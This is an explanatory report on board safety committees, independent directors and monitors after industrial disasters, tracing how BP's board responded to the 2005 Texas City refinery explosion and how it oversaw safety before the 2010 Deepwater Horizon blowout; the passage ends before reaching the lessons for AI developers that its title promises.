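# Independent safety directors and board safety committees after industrial disasters, and what they suggest for AI developers

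## How a board can affect safety

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors to oversee the business. After several industrial disasters, investigators, courts and legislators called for a director who understands the hazards, a board safety committee, or an outside expert who reports to the directors. Companies in oil, coal mining, electricity and aircraft manufacturing have had such arrangements, and some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have similar ones. It is easy to find out whether a company adopted one, but much harder to establish whether the company then behaved differently, partly because of how boards work and partly because large accidents are rare.

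### Directors and managers

A board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, sets the pay of top executives, and approves the main plans and budgets. Managers do nearly everything else, including the things that most directly affect the risk of accidents, such as scheduling maintenance or deciding when to restart a unit.

BP, the British oil company, divided authority between its board and management in a fairly typical way. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker panel after its chair, described the arrangement after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. BP's directors set goals, made broad policy and monitored the group chief executive, to whom they delegated all executive authority. They limited that authority on safety only in general terms, by requiring the chief executive to take the health, safety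 and environmental consequences of any action into account.

An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and has no material tie to the company, such as a large supply contract or a recent job there. In Britain the usual term is non-executive director. Stock exchanges and national codes set the detailed tests, which assess a director's loyalty but not their knowledge of the industry. The tests can therefore admit a retired banker who has never seen a refinery and exclude an engineer who left the company last year.

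Boards dominated by independent directors are a fairly recent idea. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board 3.0* (2019) traces the model to a 1976 book by Mel Eisenberg. Before that, directors mostly advised managers, and those who disagreed tended to resign instead of acting. The newer model gave part-time outsiders the job of monitoring management, but they still depend on management for information from inside the company. The result, in the essay's words, is "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated directors".

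Directors work part-time and have little help. Those at the largest multinationals spent about seventeen hours a month on board work, or roughly two working days, according to *Beyond the Board of Directors* (Alces, 2011). *Closing the Information Gap* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) points out that a typical board has no everyday staff of its own and relies on a company secretary or general counsel who works for management. So a director who wonders whether a refinery's relief valves work will normally have to ask the people responsible for them.

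Managers can misinform a board without lying if they wrongly believe that the safety controls work. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), observed in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) that the failures a major accident exposes often surprise senior managers, who "sincerely believed that the controls were functioning as designed".

Under American law, shareholders can challenge directors over such failures through a derivative suit, which they bring on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company, and a settlement can include changes to the board, such as the creation of a safety committee.

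Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board and to act on its warnings. Directors breach this oversight duty only through bad faith, so a clumsy system or a poor decision alone is not a breach. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for breaching this duty after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

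### Process safety and personal safety

Personal safety means preventing frequent, smaller injuries to individual workers, such as those from falls and cuts. Process safety means preventing rare, large accidents such as explosions, fires and toxic releases by keeping hazardous materials and energy under control. Handrails, training and a worker's own attention help prevent falls, but preventing explosions requires sound design, pressure relief, alarms, inspections, operating procedures and competent supervision, most of which no single worker controls. The Baker panel concluded that an effective personal safety system does not ensure an effective process safety system, and that injury rates at BP's five US refineries had not predicted their process safety performance.

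A hypothetical chemical plant with 400 workers has 12 reportable injuries in a year. American companies commonly report injuries per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 people work in a year, so the plant's rate is 3. Managers buy better gloves, repair the walkways and run a campaign on careful driving, and three years later the plant has 4 injuries a year, a rate of 1. Over the same period they trim the maintenance budget, and the share of pressure vessels, pipes and relief valves past their inspection date rises from 2 to 15 per cent.

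A board that sees only the injury rate will think the plant has become three times safer, and may pay a bonus for it, even though an explosion has probably become more likely. Less inspection could explain both trends, because opening up old equipment to inspect it is awkward manual work, and a plant that does less of it may well have fewer injuries this year.

In this example, the injury rate is a lagging indicator, which counts harm already done, while the number of overdue inspections is a leading indicator, which measures whether safeguards are working. HSE recommends pairing a leading indicator with a lagging one for every critical safeguard. It also counts failures that hurt nobody as lagging indicators, because chance often determines whether a failure ends in a small leak or a catastrophe.

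Leading indicators matter more for process safety because past accidents are poor predictors of future ones. As the Baker panel noted, large accidents are infrequent and often have unrelated causes. Leading indicators also have limits. Equipment can fail the week after an inspection, and managers under pressure can shrink a backlog of overdue work by postponing the due dates.

### Five arrangements

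Calls to put safety "on the board" can mean quite different things, and the differences affect what one should expect.

A board can name one director as responsible for safety. The OECD's *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012), a guide for leaders of hazardous businesses, includes this in its self-assessment questions. The director need not be independent or know much engineering. HSE's *Frequently asked questions* notes that some leading companies give the responsibility to the chief executive. Choosing the chief executive signals that safety is important, but it adds no check on management.

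A company can choose a director for technical expertise. British industry and regulators formed the Process Safety Leadership Group after the Buncefield fuel depot explosion of 2005. In its *PSLG Principles of Process Safety Leadership* (2009), the group asked for at least one board member "fully conversant in process safety management", who would tell the rest of the board what their decisions meant for safety.

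The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot regulate or fine companies. Its guidance for offshore oil and gas companies separates expertise from responsibility. It asks for a director with relevant education and experience, and also for a board "champion" who raises process safety at every meeting and leads the board's oversight of it. People use "safety director" for either role, and one person could fill both. The distinction matters because an expert may stay quiet if nobody has asked them to raise the subject, and a champion without training may not know what to raise.

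A board safety committee is made up of several directors who oversee safety and report to the full board. It is different from the committees of workers and managers that many factories have. It has whatever powers the board delegates to it, usually to ask for reports, question executives and recommend action.

An independent monitor is an outside expert who checks a company's progress on safety and reports to its board, a court or a regulator. The monitor has no vote, but provides a second account of conditions at the plant that does not come through the plant's managers. The Baker panel recommended that BP's board engage a monitor for at least five years to report to the directors every year.

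The last category is the executive safety department, which consists of the engineers, inspectors and auditors the company employs. They usually know far more about the hazards than any director, but they answer to management. A "safety committee" made up of executives also belongs in this category, even if its name suggests a board committee.

### From the boardroom to the plant

A director can change what happens at a plant only if the right information reaches the board, someone there understands it, the board gives it time and uses its power over budgets, pay and dismissal, and operations change as a result. Research gives reasons to doubt that this happens often. *Are boards designed to fail?* (2016) treats boards as groups that must obtain, process and share information, and its subtitle calls effective monitoring implausible. *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight*, an FM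 magazine article by the same researchers, summarises almost 300 research articles and identifies ten such barriers.

Some of the best guidance on what to look for comes from the COMAH Competent Authorities' *Major Hazard Leadership Intervention Tool* (2022), which tells British inspectors of major-hazard sites what to ask senior leaders and what good answers look like. It is specific about the evidence inspectors should look for, but it is based on earlier guidance and lessons from accidents, not on a trial showing that companies with good answers have fewer explosions.

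A board's effect on safety depends partly on the information it receives. In the invented plant, the directors needed the inspection backlog, and at a company with several plants they would need it for each site. At BP, the Baker panel found that figures for individual refineries had been combined into totals by the time formal reports reached the top of the refining and marketing business. Board papers, a monitor's reports or the records of an anonymous channel for staff concerns would show what directors received. COMAH Competent Authorities look for information on whether safety systems work, "not simply their existence".

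Directors may not understand the papers they receive. Boards often include directors with little or no experience in the company's industry, which makes executives harder to monitor, according to Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?*. Training records and careers provide some evidence of directors' understanding, but interviews provide better evidence. COMAH Competent Authorities expect leaders to be able to outline the main accident scenarios, talk through the site's safety report and explain the layers of protection between a hazard and an accident. Shareholders and researchers can rarely conduct such interviews, so they rely on biographies, which can show relevant experience, such as running a refinery, but not whether a director understood a recent report.

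Boards have limited time and seem to spend little of it on safety. The CSB cites an industry report that found process safety among the topics boards discuss least. Agendas and minutes are the obvious evidence of how much attention a board gives safety, especially minutes that record a question, the answer and a later check on whether it led to any change.

A safety committee ought to help, since it gives a few directors time for safety that the whole board lacks, though it could also let the other directors stop thinking about the subject. *Board Overload* (Shapira, 2026) argues that overloaded boards neglect long-term strategy and systemic risk. It suggests that regulators consider rolling back requirements for boards to get involved, and tell companies how to behave instead of who inside them should do what. The argument has some force against adding duties without removing any, but it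 is weaker where the neglected subject is itself a systemic risk.

The board also has to be willing to use its power. Steven Boivie, a management professor at Texas A&M University, reports that directors see their role as helping chief executives increase profits, and he doubts that directors will clash with them over how to do it. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) describe an alternative kind of director, who does the homework, asks for more information when needed, speaks up about a problem, and speaks up again if the answer is unsatisfactory.

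Good evidence that a board affects safety would be a record of it refusing a maintenance cut, withholding a bonus or removing an executive, with the reason written down at the time. Bonuses tied to safety need close scrutiny because they can reward a falling injury rate while the maintenance backlog grows. In BP's refining business, health, safety, security and environmental factors generally accounted for about 30 per cent of a bonus decision, yet the Baker panel found material deficiencies in process safety at all five of the company's US refineries. Some of a board's influence leaves no record, because managers who expect hard questions may clear the backlog before the meeting.

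Changes in operations, such as fewer overdue inspections, audit findings that stop recurring and finished repairs, are easier to measure. COMAH Competent Authorities suggest that leaders verify a random sample of completed actions and ask whether they were the right ones. It is harder to show that the board caused an improvement, because after a disaster a company may face fines, lawsuits, new rules and a change of chief executive at the same time, and any of these could explain it. Attributing an improvement to the directors requires either documents that trace it to their decision or a comparison with similar companies whose boards had no independent safety director or safety committee.

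Creating a safety committee is not evidence of any of this, because a board can create one with a single resolution, and the committee can receive the same reports from the same managers as before. BP's board already had a committee that received annual safety reports for 1999 through 2005, the year of the Texas City explosion.

A single company's accident record is not much help either. Hambrick and colleagues compare poor monitoring to smoking, because some companies with ineffective monitors escape failure and even the best monitoring does not guarantee a good outcome. If a company has a major accident at random once every 20 years on average, its chance of getting through the next five years without one is about 78 per cent. If a new committee halves the risk, the chance rises to about 88 per cent. Five years without a major accident are therefore almost as likely with a useless committee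 as with a very good one, and an accident in year three would not show which kind the company has.

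## BP after the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit that made high-octane components for gasoline. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower without drawing any off, contrary to the startup procedure. They didn't notice the mistake because of faulty instruments. According to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the liquid was 158 feet deep at 1:04 p.m., while the control screen showed 7.9 feet. The tower then overflowed, three relief valves opened, and the liquid ran into a disposal drum whose stack was open to the air. It shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

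The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum. About 43,000 residents had to stay indoors, and losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

Managers knew about some of the faults. The CSB's *Urgent Recommendation* (2005) cites a work order of 10 March in which managers acknowledged that the tower's level transmitter needed repair but postponed the work until after the restart. The disposal drum was a 1950s design. BP and Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, had passed up several chances to replace it with a flare, which burns off escaping vapour safely. The CSB found that budget pressure had influenced those decisions.

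### The budget and the board

BP took over the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco. In 1999 the head of BP's refining and marketing business told refining executives to cut fixed costs by 25 per cent, and said the figure was more a directive than a loose target. The head of one refinery thought the cut unsafe and refused to make it in full. Texas City made nearly all of it, and its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by $33 million, or 45 per cent, in a year.

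The refinery had three major accidents in 2004. In March a furnace pipe burst and started a fire that caused $30 million in damage. In May a contractor died in a fall inside a tower, and in September hot water and steam burned three workers, two of them fatally. Late that year BP's refining leadership called for another 25 per cent cut to the budget, for 2005. The refinery's manager objected that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored.

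The CSB concluded that BP's chief executive and board "did not exercise effective safety oversight". Refining executives ordered the 2005 cut, so the criticism of the directors is that they had no effective way to notice or stop such a decision. The board's Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee monitored safety, but no director had designated responsibility for it, and none had a background in refining or process safety. Voluntary British guidance had recommended since 2001 that boards name one of their members as "health and safety director", but BP, which had its headquarters in London, had not done so.

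It is less clear how much the directors knew. The CSB wrote that the safety reports sent to senior executives and the board did not mention the three accidents of 2004. But the Baker panel quoted one of the committee's annual reports that mentions a Texas City fire in the first quarter of 2004, presumably the furnace fire, and attributes it to "legacy" failings in process safety. The committee therefore seems to have heard about at least one of the three accidents.

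In a speech reported by Claims Journal (2007), CSB chair Carolyn Merritt said that executives and the board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and risk information about process safety. The Baker panel had used very similar words two months earlier, but only about executives.

The committee's papers contained both warnings and reassurance. In the report for 2002, management said it would monitor overdue inspections and loss of containment (the escape of oil, gas or chemicals from pipes and vessels). No later report gave results for either. The report for 2003 gave injury rates and the number of major incidents involving equipment integrity, which had fallen from 63 to 37. The Baker panel thought this showed a lack of understanding, because process accidents are too infrequent for year-to-year changes to reveal much.

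Conditions at individual refineries were getting worse over the same period. Loss of containment incidents at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. These incidents also rose every year at BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, and overdue inspections increased at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana. Even for 2005, management told the committee that performance excluding the Texas City explosion was in line with BP's "historical improvement trend".

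A director who had run a refinery might well have asked what had happened to the two missing indicators. But directors could have understood some of the warnings without engineering knowledge. For three years in a row, the committee received reports that parts of the company were not following its own safety rules, and according to the report for 2004, there had been "no material improvement". Any attentive director could have asked why management's remedy had failed twice.

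Expertise had not been enough further down the company either. In February 2005 two senior refining executives saw a presentation on Texas City that covered the deaths there, the overdue safety actions and a workforce survey by consultants, who had found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". According to BP's vice-president for health, safety and environment in refining, the leadership considered intervening further but did not, because the injury rate had improved. The refinery's own business plan, dated 15 March, eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

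Executives who ran refineries had much of the right information and still drew the wrong conclusion. A new director with the same background would have needed to know more than the board did and be willing to contradict the company's specialists.

### What the Baker panel asked for

The refinery had two more serious incidents in the summer of 2005. In August, the CSB issued its first urgent recommendation, asking BP's board to commission an independent panel on safety oversight and culture at the company's North American refineries. BP set up and paid for the 11-member panel, led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel reported in January 2007.

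The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people, held public meetings near all five refineries and sent technical consultants into them, but the panel had no direct contact with BP's board. Its evidence on the directors consisted of a presentation by the company secretary, the safety committee's annual reports, extracts from some of the committee's minutes and what managers said in interviews. The panel's charter also barred it from assigning blame.

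The panel found that the directors had not ensured, "as a best practice", that management put an effective process safety system in place at the US refineries. It stressed that it was judging BP against a standard of excellence and did not believe that the board had broken any legal duty. The finding is good evidence that the refineries' systems were weak and that the board had not fixed them, but it gives little idea of what individual directors asked or what answers they received.

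Most of the panel's ten recommendations concerned management. The ninth concerned the board, and asked it to do three things:

- monitor how BP carried out the panel's recommendations, and the continuing process safety performance of the refineries;
- engage an independent monitor for at least five years and publish the monitor's annual reports;
- report publicly on process safety at least as prominently as BP already reported on injuries and the environment.

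The panel also recommended that management report overdue safety actions to the board and give it leading and lagging indicators, with trends for each refinery and for all refineries combined. It wanted a reasonable set of indicators in use within six months, and warned that a long search for perfect ones would do more harm than good. It asked BP to make a significant part of refining managers' pay depend on process safety.

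The panel left BP's directors to assess what they needed to challenge management's account, and did not ask BP to appoint a director. Its commentary said that the board "may determine that it needs additional process safety resources and/or expertise". The panel also offered the directors seven principles from a 2006 British study as possible guidelines. Under these principles, every director should understand the main safety issues, and at least one should have the extra job of challenging how the company governs safety. The principles include a dedicated board committee as one option among several.

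A board could follow all of this without changing its membership. That flexibility is partly defensible, since the panel had not met the directors and could hardly judge which skills they lacked. But it left that judgment to a board that had not recognised the weakness of its own oversight.

### What the CSB asked for

The CSB was more specific when it finished its own investigation in March 2007. It asked BP's board to appoint an additional non-executive director with "specific professional expertise and experience in refinery operations and process safety", and to put that person on the board committee that oversaw safety. It also asked the board to ensure that senior executives improved incident reporting and used leading and lagging indicators.

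People often treat the two sets of recommendations as one, because both appeared in early 2007, concerned the same company and dealt with the board. The CSB's press release described them side by side. The difference matters when judging whether BP complied. Panel member Frank Bowman told a congressional committee that, on the day the panel reported, BP said it would implement the panel's recommendations (*Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman*, 2007). That promise did not cover appointing the director, which the CSB requested two months later.

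BP had already reconstituted its Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee as the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee (SEEAC) in 2006, adding "safety" to the name for the first time. The CSB still used a version of the old name in its request. BP created SEEAC after the explosion but before both sets of recommendations, so it did not do so to satisfy either of them.

### How the request for a director ended

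The CSB closed the request on 25 May 2016, more than nine years after making it. It chose the status "Acceptable Alternative Action" because BP appeared to have met the purpose of the request by other means. According to the CSB's two-page *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, BP "agreed with the spirit" of the recommendation and submitted several measures of its own. These only partly match the request.

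| What the CSB requested in 2007 | What BP had reported by 2016 |
|---|---|
| One additional non-executive director | "Several directors", with no names or dates |
| Professional expertise and experience in refinery operations and process safety | Backgrounds "related to the effective oversight of process safety" in refining and other businesses |
| A seat for that director on the safety committee | No mention of the new directors' committee seats; an independent refinery process safety expert advising SEEAC |
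| Use of leading and lagging indicators by senior executives (a separate request) | Regular review of such indicators by SEEAC and senior management |

The biggest difference is in expertise. The CSB had asked for someone with both refining and process safety experience, but a person could have a background "related to" overseeing process safety without ever having worked in a refinery. Bowman, who later became a BP director, had been responsible for more than 100 naval nuclear reactors, which is extensive safety experience, but not in refining. Experience of running a hazardous technology well arguably matters more than knowing how a distillation tower works, but the summary does not show that BP found someone with both kinds of experience the CSB had asked for.

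Using an adviser instead of a director also involves a trade-off. An adviser who specialises in refineries may know more about them than any director and, like a monitor, can inform the committee without going through management. Given how little SEEAC's predecessor learned about individual refineries, that could be more useful than another director. But an adviser has no vote and speaks when the committee asks. The adviser was arguably the better remedy if the main problem in 2004 was ignorance, but if it was the willingness to cut spending at a dangerous refinery, a director with a vote would have been better placed to object, though the other directors could still have outvoted them.

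The CSB based its decision on the measures BP had submitted, and concluded that BP "appears" to have met the intent of the request. The summary mentions no committee minutes, refinery visits or interviews with directors. This is reasonable evidence that BP had changed its arrangements, but very little evidence that the changes affected safety.

Later accounts make the result sound closer to the original request. In 2016, the CSB said only that the board had added directors with relevant backgrounds. In *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in 2025, it wrote that the board had "appointed several directors to oversee process safety". The newer wording blurs the difference between having expertise in process safety and being responsible for it. The CSB had distinguished the two in 2007, when it found that BP's board had no director with either.

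By 2025 the CSB was satisfied with the responses to 25 of its 26 Texas City recommendations. In the remaining one, it asks the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, to require a safety review before organisational changes, including mergers, staff reductions and budget cuts. Such a rule would apply to decisions like the 25 per cent cuts even if no one on the board understood refineries.

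### The monitor and the missed deadline

BP's board hired its independent monitor quickly. In May 2007 it appointed L. Duane Wilson to follow the company's progress on the Baker panel's recommendations at its five US refineries, according to PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* (2007). Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips vice-president with decades of experience in refining and engineering, had been a member of the panel.

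Wilson already knew the refineries and what the panel had meant by each recommendation, which made him a plausible check on BP's managers. But because he had helped write the recommendations, he had a stake in their success and might have been slow to conclude that they were mistaken or incomplete.

Wilson's job was also narrower than the title "independent expert" suggests. He was to report annually on how far BP had carried out the recommendations, rather than on whether the refineries had become less likely to explode. A refinery can adopt new indicators, train its managers and reorganise its audits without reducing its backlog of repairs. The Baker panel had worried about this, and told its technical consultants to check whether refineries followed their safety systems in practice or merely had "paper systems".

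After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations of the most serious kind, for which BP paid a $21 million fine. In September 2005 the company signed a settlement that gave it four years to correct the hazards at Texas City. The deadline passed on 22 September 2009, and five weeks later OSHA proposed penalties of $87.4 million, the largest in the agency's history.

The total combined penalties for two different kinds of violation. The U.S. Department of Labor, which oversees OSHA, said $56.7 million was for 270 cases in which BP had failed to correct a hazard covered by the settlement. OSHA fined BP $7,000 a day for 30 days in each case, or $210,000. The other $30.7 million was for 439 new wilful violations, many of them failures to follow accepted industry practice for pressure relief systems.

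BP contested all the citations. Keith Casey, the refinery's manager, said its efforts to improve process safety were "among the most strenuous and comprehensive" in the industry's history (Claims Journal, *BP Refinery in Texas Hit with Record $87 Million Fine*, 2009). Jordan Barab of OSHA said the refinery still had "a systemic safety problem" (Occupational Health & Safety, *BP Slammed with $87 Million Penalty, Largest OSHA Fine Ever*, 2009).

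Both could have been right, because a refinery in very poor condition can improve a great deal in four years and still be dangerous. OSHA also based the penalties only on what it thought BP had left undone, so they don't measure how much BP had repaired.

The settlements give more weight to OSHA's complaint about the old hazards. In August 2010 BP agreed to pay $50.6 million for failing to correct them, according to OSHA's timeline. The case over the new violations ended in more of a compromise. In 2012 BP settled 409 of the 439 for about $13 million, well under half of what OSHA had first proposed for the whole group. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations*, the company had corrected the hazards or would do so. A settlement does not establish that every citation was justified.

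The missed deadline is the most damaging evidence against the board from this period. By September 2009 SEEAC had existed for about three years and Wilson had been in post for more than two. BP had signed a legal agreement with a date in it, so the directors did not have to discover an obscure hazard. The new violations in relief systems were especially bad because the 2005 disaster had involved an outdated relief system, and managers had never completed the safety study of it that federal rules required.

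It is impossible to tell from the penalties whether the directors did not know how much work remained or knew and failed to get it finished in time. Wilson's job was to monitor progress on the panel's recommendations, not the OSHA settlement, so he could have reported favourably while BP had serious trouble with the settlement. A committee that relied on him alone for information about Texas City would have been making a mistake.

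Two more workers died at the refinery in 2008. In January the top of a pressure vessel blew off and killed a BP employee, and OSHA then issued four serious citations under its process safety rules. In October a front-end loader struck and killed a contractor. Only the January death was clearly a process safety accident. Alone it is weak evidence about the board, but it came nearly three years after the explosion, when BP should have been paying more attention than ever to process safety at Texas City.

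### Spending and indicators

BP promised new oversight. The Baker panel noted in 2007 that the company had also committed significant resources to its refineries and planned to increase funding and hiring. The panel said it was too early to tell whether the measures would work.

Texas City's maintenance spending rose by 33 per cent over 2003 and 2004, just before the explosion, but the CSB found that much of the increase went on unplanned shutdowns and mechanical failures. Total spending is therefore a poor guide to how well a refinery is maintained. A useful figure would separate planned inspection and replacement from emergency repairs, but the CSB's explanations for closing its recommendations give no figures for either. To judge the board, one would also need to know what directors did when managers next proposed a cut.

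There is better evidence that the information reaching the board changed. In January 2013 the CSB closed its separate request about indicators, based on an account from BP that the CSB summarised in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013). BP said it was tracking fires and explosions, loss of containment, flammable gas releases, oil spills, overdue inspections and tests, and progress on its assessments of major accident risks. It published the results internally each quarter, and said that SEEAC, refinery leaders and a group of executives all reviewed the report.

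Two of these, overdue inspections and loss of containment, were the indicators that management had promised to monitor in 2002 and then left out of its reports to the committee. If BP's account is accurate, directors were now regularly seeing figures that their predecessors had not been given. Of the reported changes, this one most directly addresses the failure before the explosion.

The CSB's summary omits the figures, so readers cannot tell from it whether overdue inspections rose or fell. It is also unclear from the summary whether SEEAC saw results for each refinery, as the Baker panel had wanted, or only company totals. The CSB accepted that BP used the indicators to improve performance but gave no example of a decision SEEAC made because of them.

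The board may not deserve all the credit for the indicators either. In April 2010, after another of the CSB's Texas City recommendations, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, released a standard set of process safety indicators for refineries and petrochemical plants. A large refiner would probably have started tracking many of the same things whatever its directors thought. The board's contribution, if it made one, was to have the figures sent to SEEAC and to act on them.

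### The Toledo fire

In 2022 a release of naphtha, a flammable petroleum liquid, led to a fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, one of the five refineries that the Baker panel had examined. In 2006 the panel found that BP had not established a "positive, trusting, and open environment" at Texas City, Whiting or Toledo. It reported signs of improvement at Texas City and Whiting but none at Toledo.

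In its workforce survey, the panel asked whether workers heard the results of investigations into process accidents and near misses. At Toledo, 27 per cent of operators and 33 per cent of engineers disagreed or tended to disagree that they did, compared with 3 and 2 per cent at BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington state.

The CSB drew a related lesson from the fire, urging companies to share what they learn from accidents throughout the organisation to prevent recurring failures "such as overflow of process vessels". It repeated this passage in its 2025 review of Texas City. An overflowing vessel had started the Texas City disaster 17 years before the fire. The CSB also described Texas City as an accident so important that everyone in the chemical industry should know about it.

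The fire is weak evidence that BP's board reforms had failed, as it was a single accident and happened sixteen years after the panel's fieldwork. The type of failure is more informative than the fact that an accident happened, because BP had every reason to know the danger of overfilled vessels and the panel had already found that lessons were poorly communicated at Toledo. Even so, the weakness could have been in the refinery's design, training or local management, and tracing it to the board would require evidence of what SEEAC knew about Toledo and when.

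### What the board can take credit for

The board clearly made some of the changes itself. It hired Wilson and added directors, and BP's reports to the CSB describe a safety committee that reviewed indicators and took outside advice. Before the explosion, the committee had depended almost entirely on management's annual summaries, so these changes were more than cosmetic. But they were changes in oversight, and there is little evidence that they affected what happened at the refineries.

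It is less clear that the board deserves credit for the repairs at Texas City. BP was legally required to make them, and OSHA inspected the site and fined the company $210,000 for each hazard it found uncorrected. Directors may have pressed managers to move faster, but the settlement and the penalties are enough to explain why BP would eventually do the work. The missed deadline also suggests that any pressure from the board was insufficient.

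After an urgent recommendation from the CSB, the American Petroleum Institute issued a standard that bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas of refineries and limits the number of non-essential people in portable buildings nearby. This was the measure most clearly aimed at what killed the 15 contractors. A refinery can follow the standard whoever sits on its board, and an inspector can check compliance by walking round the site.

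Later improvements are even harder to attribute to the response to Texas City, because the blowout of a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 gave the company a second reason to change its board. The CSB's 2016 summary does not give the dates when the new directors joined, so some of the directors BP presented as a response to the refinery explosion may have been appointed because of the blowout.

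## BP's board and the Deepwater Horizon blowout

BP's Macondo well, about 50 miles off the coast of Louisiana, blew out on 20 April 2010. The explosion and fire killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, injured 17 and caused one of the largest oil spills in history. This happened even though BP's board had a safety committee, SEEAC, and an independent expert who attended most of its meetings. The blowout is therefore evidence against the view that such arrangements prevent disasters.

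A drilling crew controls a well with a heavy fluid called mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas below. The crew at Macondo was preparing to leave the well sealed with cement so that BP could return later to produce from it. To check the seal, the crew lowered the pressure in the well and watched for signs of flow. The pressure in the drill pipe did not match the pressure in a second line into the well, which should have been a warning, but those in charge accepted the test as a success. Oil and gas started to flow as the crew replaced the mud with seawater, according to the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012).

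BP held the lease and planned the well. Transocean, a drilling contractor, owned the rig and employed most of the crew.

### What the committee looked at

SEEAC usually had four members, all non-executive directors. Walter Massey, a physicist and college president, chaired it until April 2008, when William Castell, the former head of a medical technology company, took over. Antony Burgmans had come from the consumer goods company Unilever and Tom McKillop from the drug maker AstraZeneca. Cynthia Carroll, who joined in 2008, ran the mining company Anglo American, so she had first-hand experience of a hazardous industry, but she missed three of the ten meetings she could have attended by the end of 2009. Erroll Davis, who joined in May 2009, and Paul Anderson, who joined in February 2010, both had experience of the energy industry.

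No independent member had a professional background in offshore drilling, according to the CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

BP's *Annual Report and Accounts 2007* (2008) and its next two annual reports describe the committee's work in some detail. The independent expert, Wilson, covered only BP's US refineries.

| | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee meetings | 8 | 8 | 7 |
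| Meetings Wilson attended | 3, after his appointment in May | 6, plus one private meeting | 5 |
| Refineries visited | Gelsenkirchen and Texas City | Rotterdam | One on the US west coast |
| Other operations visited | None listed | Coal-bed gas in Colorado; some members also went to Azerbaijan and a solar factory | A marine terminal, a fuel depot and a filling station |
| Reviews involving oil and gas production or transport | Latin America and the Caribbean, a Russian joint venture, a pipeline | Alaska, the same joint venture and pipeline, shipping | The same joint venture, social responsibility in Azerbaijan, the tanker fleet, a helicopter crash in the North Sea |

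Wilson attended 14 of the 23 meetings, and nobody played a similar role for drilling. Castell visited North Sea production platforms on his own in 2008, but the reports list no committee visit to a drilling rig and don't name drilling or well control as a subject the committee reviewed. Drilling may well have come up in other ways. Executives gave the committee safety figures for the whole company, and BP's annual report for 2009 records that Andy Inglis, the head of exploration and production, attended to report on his business. The only offshore accident the annual report describes him discussing was the helicopter crash, and the committee understood that a gearbox failure had caused it.

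The committee's heavy focus on refineries was understandable. In 2007, regulators and the Baker panel were both pressing for changes at Texas City, and a committee that neglected the site would have deserved severe criticism.

But the committee's work covered every significant non-financial risk, including security, employee complaints, pandemics and compliance with the code of conduct. In a review at the end of 2007, it decided to give more emphasis to operational risk and to use its time better, because its workload was growing. It nevertheless planned only seven meetings for each of the next two years, whereas the board's audit committee met 13 times in 2008.

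In its last report before the blowout, which BP published in early 2010, the committee said it received enough information to provide "overall assurance of the management's commitment" to safe operations. This is a modest claim, because managers can be committed to safety even if the safeguards don't work.

### The missing numbers

Since 2005, BP had improved the safety data it gave the board. After Wilson's appointment it created a quarterly report called the Orange Book, which went to senior executives and the board, including SEEAC. A related document, the Maroon Book, gave figures for individual regions.

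The CSB published the Maroon Book's 2009 figures for the Gulf of Mexico. They include injuries, oil spills, gas releases and 26 losses of containment at BP's own operations. The document also has rows for overdue inspections and tests, completed assessments of major accident risks, and actions arising from those assessments, but these three rows contain no numbers.

BP classed all three as leading indicators. Overdue inspections and progress on major accident assessments are also on the list that BP later gave the CSB to show it had met one of the Texas City requests. The empty rows are a good reason to be cautious about such lists, because a company can truthfully list an indicator before anyone has collected the data for it.

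The Maroon Book also left out well kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil or gas into a well. A kick is among the most useful warnings of a possible blowout, because it means the pressure in the well is no longer holding back the oil or gas underground. Transocean rigs working for BP had experienced several kicks.

The directors received the Orange Book, which covered exploration and production worldwide, so they may never have seen the empty rows for the Gulf. The CSB found that the Orange Book also gave no information on the condition of critical safety barriers and set no targets for directors to judge the results against.

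A director who had worked in drilling would probably have asked about kicks. The other gaps were easier to spot, since a director from any industry could have asked what result management had been aiming for, or whether the company-wide figures were complete for each region.

BP gave its shareholders even less information. In the annual report for 2009, the chief executive, Tony Hayward, wrote that the recordable injury rate had fallen by 20 per cent in a year. Reported major incidents in refining and marketing had fallen by 90 per cent since 2005. BP gave no comparable figure for drilling, and shareholders could not tell how many incidents the 90 per cent figure was based on.

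### Costs, bonuses and contractors

While the committee was following the refinery programme, BP's drilling managers were under heavy pressure to save money. A former vice-president of drilling and completions described "incredible pressure with respect to cost reduction in 2008 and 2009" and said he had cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars while raising production. The vice-president at the time of the blowout told the CSB that cost targets had cut the 2009 operating budget by roughly 10 per cent. His performance contract had no matching goals for process safety.

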